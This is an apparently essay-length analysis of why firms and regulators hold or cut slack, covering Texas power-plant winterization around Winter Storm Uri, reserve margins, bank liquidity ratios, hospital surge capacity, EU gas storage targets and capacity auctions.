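Firms in competitive markets have the most freedom to hold buffers that are cheap. Stocking five more days of brake valves would have cost Aisin up to 23 million yen a year, or about 3 yen for each valve it made, assuming 250 working days. No rival could have taken Toyota's customers by saving 3 yen on a valve, so competition can't explain why the stock was so low. Toyota's far larger chip reserve did not make its cars too expensive to compete either.

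Expensive buffers are harder to keep. Empty beds once made up about 18% of American hospitals' costs. A firm selling an ordinary product on thin margins could not bear an extra cost of that size if its rivals had none, but it could if they bore it too. As Alchian put it, the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". Firms can therefore keep costly slack for a long time, but once one of them cuts it, the same competitive pressure would remove it within a few years.

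Market power, meaning a firm's ability to charge more without losing its customers to rivals, gives it more room to hold slack. The careful firm that lost 0.5 a year at a revenue of 100.5 would earn 9 a year at a revenue of 110. Higher margins also make running out of stock more costly. In the newsvendor example, a firm that loses 9 in profit on every missed sale should hold a buffer of 26 units, while one that loses only 1 should hold none. Slate Star Codex observes that Bell Labs and Xerox did some of their most famous research while their owners had monopolies. It also tentatively suggests that Japan's post-war tariffs gave Toyota time to develop its production methods, so protection from competition may have contributed to lean production itself.

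But a firm with market power does not have to hold slack. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a monopolist may instead pay himself a bonus and buy a yacht. Customers who have nowhere else to go will also wait when the firm fails them, so the profit it loses on a missed sale falls from 9 towards zero. American freight railroads had many such customers and still cut their staff heavily. Private-equity owners of airports did better where airlines had another airport nearby.

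Competition therefore tends to protect slack when customers can see which firms are reliable and will pay for reliability. Passengers notice a crowded terminal on every trip, but almost no car buyer knows how many days' supply of brake valves the manufacturer has in stock. A carmaker that doubles that stock gains no sales until its rivals have to stop production.

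## Why were Texas power plants not winterized before February 2021?

Electricity customers cannot choose to buy from a reliable power plant, because every plant feeds the same grid. Texas tried to solve this problem by letting prices rise in a shortage. Any plant still running could then earn hundreds of times the usual rate, so owners seemed to have a strong reason to winterize their plants by insulating pipes, heating instruments and protecting the fuel supply. But when Winter Storm Uri hit in February 2021, many of them had not done so, or not well enough.

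### What failed in the storm

Texas nominally had plenty of slack in its power supply. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90% of the state's demand. *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*, by Hartley, Medlock and Hung, reports that ERCOT could call on about 80,400 megawatts (MW) of winter capacity. That was 20% more than the highest demand in ERCOT's worst-case scenario for that winter.

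A power plant that can't run in the cold provides no spare capacity during a winter storm. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid (NERC), found that an average of 34,000 MW was unavailable in ERCOT for more than two days, nearly half of the record winter demand. Early on February 15, operators had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 MW from shutting down automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid. They prevented this by cutting off customers, and at the worst point they were cutting 20,000 MW of demand. Some people had no power for four days. At least 210 people died, and estimates of the economic loss range from $80 billion to $130 billion.

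Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, 1,045 generating units broke down, lost output or failed to start. Freezing caused 44% of these failures, and fuel problems, mostly gas shortages, caused 31%. Mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures fell, caused another 21%. Gas plants made up 58% of the units and wind farms 27%.

Gas and electricity failed together because each depends on the other. In *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, Golding, Kumar and Mertens describe a "death spiral" in which blackouts cut power to gas wells, processing plants and compressors, so power plants received less gas and the blackouts got worse.

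A storm in February 2011 had also caused blackouts in Texas, and federal investigators then recommended that plants prepare for winter. They repeated the advice after a cold spell in 2018. Texas passed no law requiring winterization after the 2011 storm, and ten years later 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no winterization plan.

### A price meant to reward readiness

Texas has an energy-only market, which pays generators for energy and short-term reserves but not for the long-term availability of their capacity. A plant that runs only in emergencies must therefore earn its whole income in a few hours. To make this possible, state regulators let the price rise to $9,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in a shortage. This was their estimate of the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each MWh not delivered.

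Cramton (2022), in *Fostering Resiliency with Good Market Design*, calculates what this offered the owner of a 1,000 MW gas plant in Uri. The crisis lasted 103 hours, so a plant that ran throughout would have earned

$9,000 × 1,000 × 103 = $927 million,

before paying for fuel. That is nearly the cost of building a new plant of the same size. An owner who had already sold the power at a fixed price had just as much at stake, because a plant that failed to deliver had to make up the shortfall at $9,000 per MWh. Cramton, who sat on ERCOT's board until 2021, concludes that no market has stronger incentives to perform.

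*Beyond capacity* (Shu and Mays, 2022) describes economists' two main explanations for why electricity markets may still build too little. The first is "missing money", where price limits and other interventions keep generators from earning enough in a shortage. The second is "missing markets", where investors can't find anyone to share their risks even if prices are high enough. Texas had committed to full-strength shortage prices, so it should have avoided the missing money problem.

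### Would winterization have paid?

In *Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization*, Gruber, Gauster and colleagues (2021) simulated how the 2021 power system would have coped with the weather of the previous 71 years. They estimated how much electricity Texans would have used each hour and how many plants the cold would have disabled. The simulated system ran seriously short of power nine times, in 1951, 1962, 1963, 1979, 1982, 1983, 1985, 1989 and 2021. Winter Storm Uri, in 2021, caused the largest total shortage, although some earlier freezes were colder. The researchers found no sign that severe freezes were becoming rarer as the climate warmed.

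They then drew 10,000 random thirty-year periods from these years and added up what a winterized plant would earn in each. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the first gigawatt (1,000 MW) of winterized gas plant would earn $1.06 billion on average. Winterizing it and the gas wells that supply it would cost about $450 million.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. The nine shortages lasted 595 hours in total, or an average of 8.4 hours a year. At $9,000 per MWh, a gigawatt of capacity that ran through all of them would earn about $75 million a year on average. Thirty years of that income has a present value of about $1.16 billion at a 5% discount rate.

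Each additional gigawatt of winterized plant earns less, because it makes shortages shorter and smaller. By the fourteenth gigawatt, average revenue falls to $520 million, and about 15 gigawatts of gas plant would have been worth winterizing. Excluding 2021, which owners could not have known about, lowers that only to 13 gigawatts. On average, then, the market would have paid for a great deal of winterization that owners did not do.

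The price limit of $9,000 per MWh was too low to pay for all the winterization that was worth doing. Gruber and colleagues divide a loss of $130 billion by the electricity that customers went without and get about $87,000 per MWh, almost ten times the limit. If that is right, winterizing the fifteenth gigawatt, which only just pays for itself at $9,000, would prevent losses worth nearly ten times its cost. Most of that benefit would go to people other than the plants' owners.

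The $87,000 figure uses the top of the range of estimates; the bottom, $80 billion, gives about $54,000. Golding and colleagues used a very different method and valued all the lost power at only $4.3 billion. They valued a megawatt-hour at $6,733 for firms and only $118 for households. The household figure comes partly from ordinary retail prices, so it is a poor measure of what heating is worth to a family in a freezing house.

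Some precautions were so cheap that they would almost certainly have been profitable. The federal inquiry into the 2011 storm estimated that suitable equipment would cost between $50,000 and $500,000 per gas plant. Golding and colleagues put the cost for all 162 gas plants in Texas at no more than $95 million in today's money, or less than $600,000 each. At $9,000 per MWh, a plant of only 100 MW earns that in 40 minutes. Such equipment might not have withstood a storm as bad as Uri, and it would not have kept gas flowing to the plants, but its cost can't explain why owners didn't install it.

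### Why owners might refuse a profitable investment

The $1.06 billion is an average, and the value varies widely from one thirty-year period to another. In the simulation, winterizing the first gigawatt of gas plant lost money in 16% of cases, and winterizing the tenth did in 36%. If investors discount at 10% a year instead of 5%, the first gigawatt is worth only $650 million, and the amount of gas plant worth winterizing falls from 15 gigawatts to 7.

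The actual weather record was unusually unfavorable to owners who winterized early. After 1989, the simulation shows no severe shortage until 2021. An owner who winterized a gigawatt at the start of 1990, with the price rules of 2021 already in force, would have waited 31 years to earn about $950 million during Uri. Discounted at 5% a year, that sum was worth about $210 million in 1990, less than half the cost of winterizing.

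The simulation might also understate this risk, because it draws each year independently. Five of the nine bad winters fell between 1979 and 1989, and none fell in the next 31 years. If bad winters are independent, a gap at least that long has about a 9% chance of appearing somewhere in a 71-year record, so it may well be luck. But if cold winters come in clusters, an owner is more likely to see none during a plant's lifetime.

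Mays, Craig and colleagues argue that markets like the one in Texas underinvest in resilience because investors dislike risk and can't trade enough of it away. Shu and Mays represent this dislike with a formula:

value = *β* × (average return) + (1 − *β*) × (average return in the worst cases).

The average over the worst cases is called conditional value at risk, and a lower *β* means a more cautious investor. Suppose winterizing a plant costs $450 million and returns $700 million on average, but only $250 million on average in the worst 30% of cases. An investor with a *β* of 0.5 values the return at $475 million and winterizes the plant, while one with a *β* of 0.2 values it at $340 million and refuses. Both already estimate the risk of a rare freeze correctly, so in this example more accurate estimates would not change either decision.

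A contract between a plant owner and an electricity retailer, which buys power from generators and sells it to households, could solve the problem. Suppose the retailer paid the owner a fixed $50 million a year for one gigawatt of winterized capacity and in return kept what the plant earned in shortages. Thirty years of these payments would be worth about $770 million today, well above the cost of winterizing, and the owner would no longer have to worry about when the next freeze will come. The retailer would get protection worth about $75 million a year on average, which is more than the fee.

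A retailer has limited interest in such a deal, however, because when its customers lose power, it no longer has to buy electricity for them, and the customers bear most of the harm. Mays and colleagues therefore discuss two remedies. Regulators could require retailers to sign contracts with generators, or require someone to compensate customers for electricity they do not receive.

*Risk of winterization cost explains unpreparedness of Texan power system*, a summary of the simulation by one of the researchers, suggests that the financial risk of winterizing may be the most important reason plants were unprepared. Its claim that an owner who does nothing faces no loss is too strong. As Cramton points out, owners who had sold their power in advance owed enormous sums if they failed to deliver it, so winterizing would have reduced their risk. Shu and Mays raise the possibility that some owners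 counted on bankruptcy to limit their losses. It would help to know whether plants that had sold power in advance were better prepared than those that had not.

The risk explanation also fits wind farms poorly. Gruber and colleagues calculate that winterizing a turbine costs about 5% of the original investment and would be profitable even for a fairly cautious owner, yet ice disabled many turbines. Golding and colleagues are less optimistic about costs. They say that heated blades can cost $400,000 per turbine and can't feasibly be fitted to existing turbines, but that cheaper coatings and lubricants would work in most cases.

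### Misjudging the cold and the gas supply

Owners may have thought their plants were ready. FERC and NERC found that 81% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures the unit was supposed to withstand. An owner who trusts the design temperature expects to collect the $9,000 anyway and sees nothing to gain from further protection. Part of the error came from ignoring wind and freezing rain, which can chill or ice up equipment well before the air reaches the design temperature.

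ERCOT also underestimated the danger. *Enhancing the reliability of bulk power systems* (Lo Prete and Blumsack, 2023) compares ERCOT's most extreme scenario for that winter with what happened. The scenario assumed that demand would peak at 67,208 MW, but without the blackouts it would have reached about 76,800 MW. Unexpected failures of coal, gas and nuclear plants were more than two and a half times what ERCOT had allowed for. ERCOT had based the scenario on the 2011 storm, when the temperature in Dallas fell to 13°F (−11°C). In February 2021 it fell to −2°F (−19°C).

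Lo Prete and Blumsack also criticize the common assumption among grid planners that each plant fails independently of the others. Suppose a grid has 100 plants, each with a 10% chance of being out at the winter peak. If the failures are independent, the chance that 30 or more are out together is about one in 40 million. Now suppose each plant's chance of failure rises to 30% in one winter out of ten because of extreme cold, and is just under 8% in the other nine. The average is still 10%, but 30 or more plants will be out together in about one winter in twenty. A planner can therefore know every plant's average failure rate accurately and still hold far too little capacity in reserve.

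Gas supply is a separate problem because plant owners usually don't control it. Hartley and colleagues stress that nobody had identified and dealt with the risks along the fuel supply chain. They cite ERCOT's estimate that fuel shortages caused about a third of the lost gas generation, or 6,500 MW. Many gas plants had bought fuel or pipeline space on terms that let suppliers cut them off when gas was scarce.

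This weakens the case that winterizing was profitable for an individual owner. Gruber and colleagues' cost of $450 million includes either gas wells or gas storage at the plant, and they assume owners have protected themselves against high gas prices. An owner who protected only the plant might have had no gas when the electricity price reached $9,000. A well owner had little reason to spend money so that somebody else's power plant could collect that price. Firms in Elliott, Golub and Leduc's model of supply networks underinvest in reliability for the same reason.

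One of the worst weaknesses was probably cheap to fix. Utilities could have kept the power on at gas wells and compressors while cutting off other customers if someone had told them which sites were critical. This would have required better information but no extra capacity, and neither the price cap nor investors' risk aversion explains why utilities lacked that information.

### How the neighbours did

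If the energy-only market caused the lack of preparation, plants under other arrangements should have been better prepared. The storm also hit the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), whose grid runs through the plains states north of Texas, and MISO South, which covers Louisiana and parts of the states around it. Utilities in both regions had to show in advance that they had enough capacity, and many could recover their spending through rates approved by regulators, so neither region relied on shortage prices alone.

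| February 2021 | ERCOT | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average capacity unavailable at the worst time (MW) | 34,000 | 20,000 | 14,500 |
| Share of units with no winterization plan | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| Most demand cut off at once for lack of power (MW) | 20,000 | 2,718 | 700 |

These figures from FERC and NERC don't suggest that the energy-only market made owners unusually careless, since SPP had twice ERCOT's share of units without a plan. The neighbours' blackouts were much smaller mainly because they could import power from further east, where the cold was less severe. Up to 13,000 MW flowed into MISO, which passed some of it on to SPP. ERCOT could import little more than 1,000 MW because Texas had kept its grid almost separate from the rest of the country, so it could use little of the slack in other regions.

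A capacity market, which pays generators in advance for promising to be available, might not have done better. Lo Prete and Blumsack note that the penalties for breaking such promises elsewhere in the United States were lower than the $9,000 a Texas plant gave up by failing. They acknowledge that market incentives are too weak for rare disasters, but blame the crisis mainly on poor planning and on failing to see how gas and electricity depended on each other.

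El Paso Electric, a regulated utility in far west Texas that belongs to the western grid instead of ERCOT, winterized its plants after the 2011 storm and kept nearly all its customers supplied in 2021. As a monopoly, it could expect regulators to let it recover the cost of winterizing from customers, whether or not another freeze came. But winterization was not the only reason for its success, because the storm was milder in El Paso and the utility could draw power from neighbours to its west.

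### What compulsory weatherization changed

After Winter Storm Uri, the Texas legislature required power plants to prepare for extreme weather, and ERCOT began inspecting them in the winter of 2021–22. Regulators also cut the limit on wholesale electricity prices to $5,000 per megawatt-hour. All else equal, the lower limit would reduce the average revenue from the first winterized gigawatt from $1.06 billion to about $590 million. Texas therefore now relies more on regulation, and less on the revenue from high prices, to get plants winterized.

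In *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop*, Kezell (2026), who directs ERCOT's inspections, compares the winter storms since then. The severity score reflects how cold each storm was and how long it lasted. The last column covers plants that operators can turn on when needed, which excludes wind and solar.

| Storm | Severity score | Share of dispatchable capacity out at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 2,887 | 33.1% |
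| Landon, February 2022 | 324 | 12.6% |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
| Heather, January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| Enzo, January 2025 | 475 | 9.9% |
| Kingston, February 2025 | 467 | 7.7% |
| Fern, January 2026 | 722 | 7.1% |

Uri was four times as severe as Fern, so comparing the two would be misleading. Elliott is a much better comparison, and the share of capacity out of action fell by more than 60% from Elliott to Fern. Heather also disabled less capacity than Elliott, only a little over half as much, even though it was considerably more severe.

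However, Elliott came in the second winter of inspections, so this improvement happened after the rule was already in force. The rule alone was evidently not enough at first. ERCOT had carried out 324 inspections by the end of the first winter and 4,588 by the end of the fifth. It gave owners of power plants and transmission equipment extra time to correct problems in 75 cases in the winter of Elliott and in none in the winter of Fern. This is consistent with inspections gradually making owners comply, although owners may also have learned from Elliott where their plants were weak.

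Over the same years, the Texas grid also gained reserves and batteries, and some plants began storing backup fuel, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). Backup fuel kept only 340 MW running during Fern, roughly half a percent of dispatchable capacity, so it can explain very little of the fall in outages.

These changes and the behaviour of large customers matter more for explaining why Fern caused no blackouts across the grid. ERCOT (2026) estimated that oil and gas companies cut their demand by about 4,200 MW at the peak, and cryptocurrency miners by about 4,100 MW. Miners that can switch off for a morning provide a useful buffer, which did not exist on that scale in 2021.

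Other regions have improved too, which makes it harder to credit the Texas rule for the improvement in Texas. In September 2026 FERC published a joint review with NERC of Fern and a second storm, Gianna. They found that outages across the country were similar to those of January 2025 and lower than in earlier storms. They credited new national standards for cold weather, earlier preparation and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, adds that power transfers between regions helped avoid blackouts. Because the national standards also apply outside Texas, the state cannot be compared with a neighbour that has no rule. FERC and NERC were also judging the effects of their own recommendations.

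Texas still seems to have done well by comparison. Goggin (2026) told Congress that 25% of gas capacity was out in SPP and 12% in PJM, a large eastern grid with a capacity market. Niskanen Center and Grid Strategies measured these outages at peak demand during Fern, whereas the Texas figure of 7.1% is for the moment when the most capacity was out. This difference in method doesn't make Texas look better, but differences in the weather might.

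Grid operators across the country declared 26 energy emergencies during Winter Storm Fern, Power Magazine reported, and NERC's chief executive called the storm "a near-miss event". In Texas, no storm since Uri in 2021 has been even half as severe by ERCOT's score, so the winterized plants and the gas wells that supply them have not yet had to operate in cold that bad.

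## Can regulation force firms to hold slack?

The Texas weatherization rule makes owners protect the plants they already have. Regulators can also require firms to hold spare capacity. The usual reason, which John Kay gives for electricity, is that spare capacity is worth more to the public than to the firm that owns it, so regulators ask for more than the industry would choose.

### One shortfall in ten years

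Many American grid planners aim for no more than one power shortfall every ten years on average. To set a reserve margin, they simulate the grid under many combinations of weather and breakdowns and add capacity until shortfalls are rare enough to meet that target.

A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose a grid can run short only at its yearly peak, when it expects demand of 10,000 MW and expects 8% of its capacity to be out of action. The gap between available capacity and demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 MW. The chance of a shortage is 10% a year if the average gap is 1.28 standard deviations, or 640 MW. The grid then needs 10,640 MW available on average, which takes

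10,640 / 0.92 = 11,565 MW

of installed capacity, a reserve margin of about 16%. One shortage in a hundred years would require about 21%.

The required margin is reliable only if the simulation behind it is accurate. If plants tend to fail together, so that the true standard deviation is 1,000 MW, a 16% margin leaves the grid short about one year in four. A utility that must hold 16% has little reason to hold more, since the extra capacity would mostly protect other utilities' customers. The required margin therefore tends to become the actual one, and any error in it affects the whole grid. Regulators can respond by recalculating the margin often and testing it against failures that affect many plants at once, such as a gas shortage.

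Counting events also gives a brief shortage the same weight as a four-day disaster. In 2024 Texas adopted a standard that also limits how long shortfalls last and how large they are, which ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) explains. Shortfalls in the simulations must average no more than 0.1 a year. None may last 12 hours or more, and none may be larger than utilities can safely manage by cutting off groups of customers in turn. A grid that suffered a storm like Uri once a decade could meet the frequency limit but would fail the duration limit. The result still depends on which storms the planners simulate. The standard also doesn't require any particular company to build a plant. ERCOT presents the criteria as a way to identify changes in market design or policy.

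The length of shortfalls also determines whether the standard is worth its cost. Suppose one more megawatt of capacity costs $100,000 a year. If shortfalls come once in ten years and last three hours, that megawatt prevents an average of 0.3 MWh of lost power a year, at more than $330,000 per MWh. The highest estimate of what lost power cost Texans during Uri is far lower, at about $87,000 per MWh. If shortfalls come just as often but last 70 hours, the extra capacity costs about $14,000 per MWh, well below that estimate.

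### How much cash must a bank keep?

A bank needs slack in the form of cash, or assets it can quickly sell, in case many customers withdraw their money at once. Left to themselves, British banks gradually held less and less of this slack. Goodhart's *Liquidity risk management* cites an estimate that liquid assets fell from about 30% of the big banks' total assets in the 1950s to about 1% by the 2008 financial crisis.

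After that crisis, regulators agreed on an international minimum called the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquid assets / projected net outflows over 30 days ≥ 100%.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 in insured household deposits and 200 in uninsured company deposits. Under the rule, the bank must assume that 3% of the household deposits and 40% of the company deposits will leave within 30 days, a total of 30 + 80 = 110. It expects 10 in loan repayments over the same period, so its projected net outflow is 100. If it holds 110 in liquid assets, its ratio is 110%. If those assets earn one percentage point less than loans, holding them costs the bank 1.1 a year.

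Allen and Gale (2017), in *How Should Bank Liquidity be Regulated?*, ask which market failure liquidity rules are meant to correct. One answer is collective moral hazard, which Farhi and Tirole modeled and which led them to recommend a minimum liquidity requirement.

### The last taxi at the station

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, uses a parable to show the main weakness of such minimums. A traveller reaches a station late at night and finds one taxi left. The driver can't take her anywhere, because a local by-law requires one taxi to be at the station at all times. Goodhart (2021) was still defending the comparison many years after the crisis, in *Misdiagnosing risk a defense of the ‘taxi fable’*.

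The bank in the example is in much the same position as the driver. If companies withdraw 20, its liquid assets fall to 90. Its projected outflow falls by only 8, to 92, because it no longer includes the withdrawn deposits. The ratio is now about 98%. The bank held 110 for a crisis but could pay out only about 17 before it reached the minimum.

The actual rule is a little less strict than the parable suggests. The international standard lets banks fall below 100% during periods of stress, and an American bank that does so must notify its regulator and may have to submit a plan for returning to 100%. But a bank may be afraid to use this freedom. GlobalCapital's *Liquidity is the problem, not the solution* argues that the market would probably find out and conclude that the bank was in serious trouble.

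Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, makes the same complaint in *Liquidity Resiliency, Financial Stability, and the Role of the Federal Reserve*, calling the ratio "an isolated, unusable buffer" in times of stress. Banks that won't touch their liquid assets have to raise cash from less liquid ones, which makes the stress worse. She adds that in normal times banks hold well over the minimum to avoid any risk of breaching it, and so lend less. This is an exception to the idea that firms hold exactly the required minimum. When a breach would have serious consequences, a firm holds extra, and it may feel able to use only that extra.

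Bowman's speech contains no data, and the best-known test is hard to interpret. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached Europe and America, companies drew heavily on their credit lines and regulators urged banks to use their buffers. Large banks generally kept their ratios above 100%, as the parable predicts. But central banks were also lending on a huge scale and deposits were rising fast, so few large banks needed to go lower. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what banks would do if they were short of cash.

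One reply is to let the regulator lower the minimum in a crisis. If it dropped from 100% to 50%, the bank in the example could pay out 75 instead of 17. Because the change would apply to every bank, a falling ratio would also be a weaker sign that a particular bank was in trouble. Regulators already do this with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its countercyclical capital buffer, which it raises in good times, from 1% of risk-weighted assets to zero. This helps only if banks were required to build the buffer earlier, when it looked unnecessary. The United States had kept its own version at zero throughout the preceding expansion, so it had nothing to release.

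Regulators can also make the penalties for using slack increase gradually. Banks that draw on a separate capital buffer may keep operating but face limits on dividends, which tighten as the buffer shrinks. Managers may still avoid using the buffer because shareholders dislike losing dividends.

### Banks outside the rule

On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits. They tried to take out another $100 billion the next morning, and regulators closed the bank. The bank did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, because regulators had loosened the rules for most banks of its size in 2019. The Federal Reserve later estimated that in December 2022 the bank had about 9% less in liquid assets than the older rules would have required.

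The full rule might therefore have forced the bank to raise cash or change its funding months earlier. But it would not have covered the run itself, because customers wanted to withdraw more than 80% of the deposits within two days, while the ratio assumes that 40% of a typical company's uninsured deposits leave in a month. Credit Suisse, which did have to meet the ratio, reported 144% at the end of 2022 and still needed a rescue the following March. Its customers doubted that the bank had a future, and enough cash for thirty days did not reassure them.

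Risk can end up outside a rule through exemptions, or because business moves to firms the rule doesn't cover. If the rule adds 1.1 a year to a bank's costs, an investment fund that makes the same loans without holding liquid assets can charge borrowers less. This does no harm if the fund's investors have agreed to leave their money in for ten years, but it recreates the problem if they can withdraw tomorrow. The natural remedy is to apply the rule to any firm that promises quick withdrawals, whatever it calls itself, though if the rule has a size threshold, some firms will always be just below it.

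Recent American proposals would mostly loosen bank liquidity rules, despite the bank failures of 2023. In March 2026 senior officials called liquidity "the next big-ticket item" for reform, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators set sights on liquidity coverage ratio reform* (2026). They want the liquidity coverage ratio to count some of what a bank could borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends against collateral such as ordinary loans. Orrick (2026) reports that the amount counted would be capped and limited to borrowing against collateral the bank had already placed with the Fed.

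If the cap let the example bank count 20 of borrowing capacity, the bank could meet the minimum with 80 in liquid assets. A good argument for this is that Silicon Valley Bank could not move enough collateral to the Fed in time, and the reform would reward banks for doing so in advance. But it would replace some of a bank's own slack with a promise of public lending, and Bowman herself says that banks avoid the discount window because borrowing there looks like weakness. The reform would make banks safer only if officials also overcame that reluctance.

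Regulators are also moving to loosen capital rules. In March 2026, American regulators proposed changes that Federal Reserve staff expected to lower requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next tier and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to OBA (2026). In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the capital the banking system needs from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. Some of the old requirements may have been too high. Still, these reductions come as memories of 2008 are fading, and the fewest people defend a mandate at such times.

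### Surge beds and medical stockpiles

A hospital can prepare for an emergency without keeping many beds empty. American federal programmes have promoted a goal called immediate bed availability, which is to make 20% of a hospital's staffed beds available within four hours. The hospital with 200 beds and 170 patients would need 40 beds. It already has 30 empty, so it would have to free ten more by sending some patients home early and postponing planned operations.

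Here the planned operations serve as the buffer, and a hospital can postpone them without breaking any rule. The burden falls on the patients who wait. Postponement works well after a train crash but much less well in a pandemic, because after several months the postponed operations become urgent too. Medicare's rules are looser still, requiring hospitals to write and rehearse emergency plans but not to keep a set number of spare beds.

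Stockpiles can last longer, but only if someone keeps paying to maintain them. In 2006 California bought mobile hospitals, thousands of ventilators and millions of masks for a future pandemic. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped funding their upkeep to save less than $6 million a year. The stockpile was one of the easiest things to cut because nobody was using it.

Finland requires companies that make or import certain medicines to hold between three and ten months of normal consumption. They can sell the oldest packs first and replace them, so little goes out of date. When supplies run short, the country's medicines agency may let a company draw its stock below the required amount. The requirement also applies to competitors, so it puts no company at a disadvantage.

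### Europe's gas targets

Gas storage avoids the taxi problem almost by design. Europe uses much more gas in winter than in summer, so companies fill underground stores before winter and empty them during it. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union required its members to have their stores 90% full by November 1 each year, but not to keep them full after that date.

The rule seemed to work very well at first. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposing to extend for two years the regulation* noted in March 2025 that the EU had always reached 90% before the deadline. But high prices and fear of shortages gave companies and governments their own reasons to store gas in those years. A year in which storing gas lost money would be a harder test of the rule.

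Suppose gas costs 30 euros per MWh in summer and 33 in winter, and storage costs 2. A trader who stores gas earns 1 euro per MWh. If a supply shock pushes the summer price to 50 while traders expect 45 by winter, they would lose 7 euros on each MWh they store. Storing another 10 million MWh would then lose 70 million euros, which taxpayers or customers would have to cover. This could still be worthwhile if each stored MWh had a 2% chance of preventing 1,000 euros of damage, an expected benefit of 20 euros, but traders wouldn't receive that benefit. A known deadline can also raise summer prices, because sellers can charge more when they know that buyers have to fill their stores. Rzeczpospolita's *Bruksela odpowiada na apele państw UE. Gaz ma być tańszy* (2026) reports that some governments complain that the 90% rule raises prices.

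The EU loosened the rule in 2025, after three winters with full stores. *Regulation (EU) 2025/1733* lets countries reach 90% at any time between October 1 and December 1, and makes the intermediate targets for the rest of the year indicative. In difficult conditions, such as high prices or a small gap between summer and winter prices, a country may fall short by 10 percentage points. The Commission, the EU's executive, can allow another 5 for one season, and a few countries with large gas production or slow-filling stores can subtract 5 more. An earlier draft was looser still, and the Commission thought it would in effect reduce the goal to 67%, according to an unnamed source quoted in Energy Connects' *EU Nations Support More Leeway to Fill Gas Storage Before Winter*.

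These exceptions apply when filling is expensive, which is often when gas is scarce and a reserve is most valuable. The war in Iran disrupted energy markets in 2026 and left less gas in storage. German stores were close to full on November 1 each year from 2022 to 2024. They were 75% full in 2025, after the government lowered its targets, and about 61.5% full in 2026, against a national target of around 70%, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany widely misses winter gas storage target, fuelling calls for mandatory filling* (2026). The fall in 2025 suggests that the higher targets had kept stocks up, although calmer markets may explain part of it. The 2026 result shows that even a lower target does little if a government is unwilling to enforce it. The German government had long resisted intervening because it feared higher prices for consumers.

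The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Kommission will weg von festen Füllzielen für Gasspeicher* reports that EU gas stores were about 75% full on November 1 and 64% full on December 2. Stored gas normally covers about 30% of winter consumption. If that figure assumes stores that are 90% full, stores that start at 75% would cover about 25%. Low stocks also reduce the pressure underground, so gas comes out more slowly, and the German storage industry warns of trouble in a cold spell from February onwards. The industry would profit from compulsory filling, but the effect of low pressure on withdrawal is not disputed. Euronews' *EU warned of gas shortfall of up to 15%* (2026) reported a warning about what could happen in a severe winter, while the EU's advisers and the German government consider supplies adequate.

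On December 2 the Commission proposed letting the filling targets lapse at the end of 2027 (Euronews, *Brussels set to scrap EU gas storage targets*, 2026). Countries would rely more on their own risk assessments. A draft would require each country to be able to supply households through seven days of extreme cold, 30 days of high demand, or 30 days without a major supplier (Oren, *EU rethinks mandatory gas storage as early cold exposes energy security gaps*, 2026). Ben McWilliams, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, argues that dropping the targets could make sense now that Europe can import much more gas by ship.

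There is a reasonable case for judging a gas reserve by whether it can do what it is needed for instead of by how full the stores are, since a country with several import terminals may need less stored gas than one that depends on a single pipeline. The EU's oil rules have a related weakness, because they require minimum stocks but let countries hold much of them as crude. The Commission now wants them to hold more diesel and jet fuel, which users need at once in an emergency.

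However, separate national plans may count the same gas twice. Two countries can each assume they will buy extra shiploads in a cold winter, even though both will be bidding for the same ones. A country can also leave its neighbours to pay for storage and buy gas from them later. The present law limits this by requiring countries without storage to arrange for gas equal to 15% of their yearly consumption to be held elsewhere.

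Germany plans to replace its own targets for filling gas storage in 2027 with a strategic reserve that the state would hold for emergencies. This would keep a fixed amount of gas in storage even in a year when prices discourage storing it, but companies might store less themselves if they expect the state to supply gas in a shortage.

The European Parliament and the member countries still have to consider the Commission's proposal. The present targets expire on December 31, 2027, even if the two sides agree on nothing. A law with no expiry date would be harder to end in a calm year, because someone would have to vote to repeal it.

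## Can slack be paid for through markets, insurance and contracts?

Customers or governments can pay firms to hold slack instead of ordering them to. The owner of a spare power plant then earns money in calm years and doesn't have to wait decades for an emergency. But it is hard to tell how much extra slack the payments secure, because many owners would have kept their plants anyway, and some plants fail in the emergencies their owners were paid to cover.

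### How a capacity auction works

A capacity market pays power plant owners for promising that their plants will be available, to make up for the "missing money" they can't earn by selling electricity. Suppose a plant costs $100,000 a year per megawatt and earns $40,000 from selling electricity. The missing $60,000 comes to about $164 per megawatt per day.

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. It buys most of its capacity in a yearly auction, normally three years ahead. Before the auction, PJM sets the most each plant may sell, called its accredited capacity. This is the plant's maximum output, reduced according to how reliably PJM expects it to run when the grid is under most strain. In the latest auction, PJM's benchmark plant could sell 79% of its maximum output.

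PJM also sets a demand curve, which shows the most it will pay for each additional megawatt. The curve slopes downwards because extra capacity matters less once the grid has plenty. Plant owners state the lowest price they will accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers until the next offer is above the curve. Every plant it accepts gets the same clearing price.

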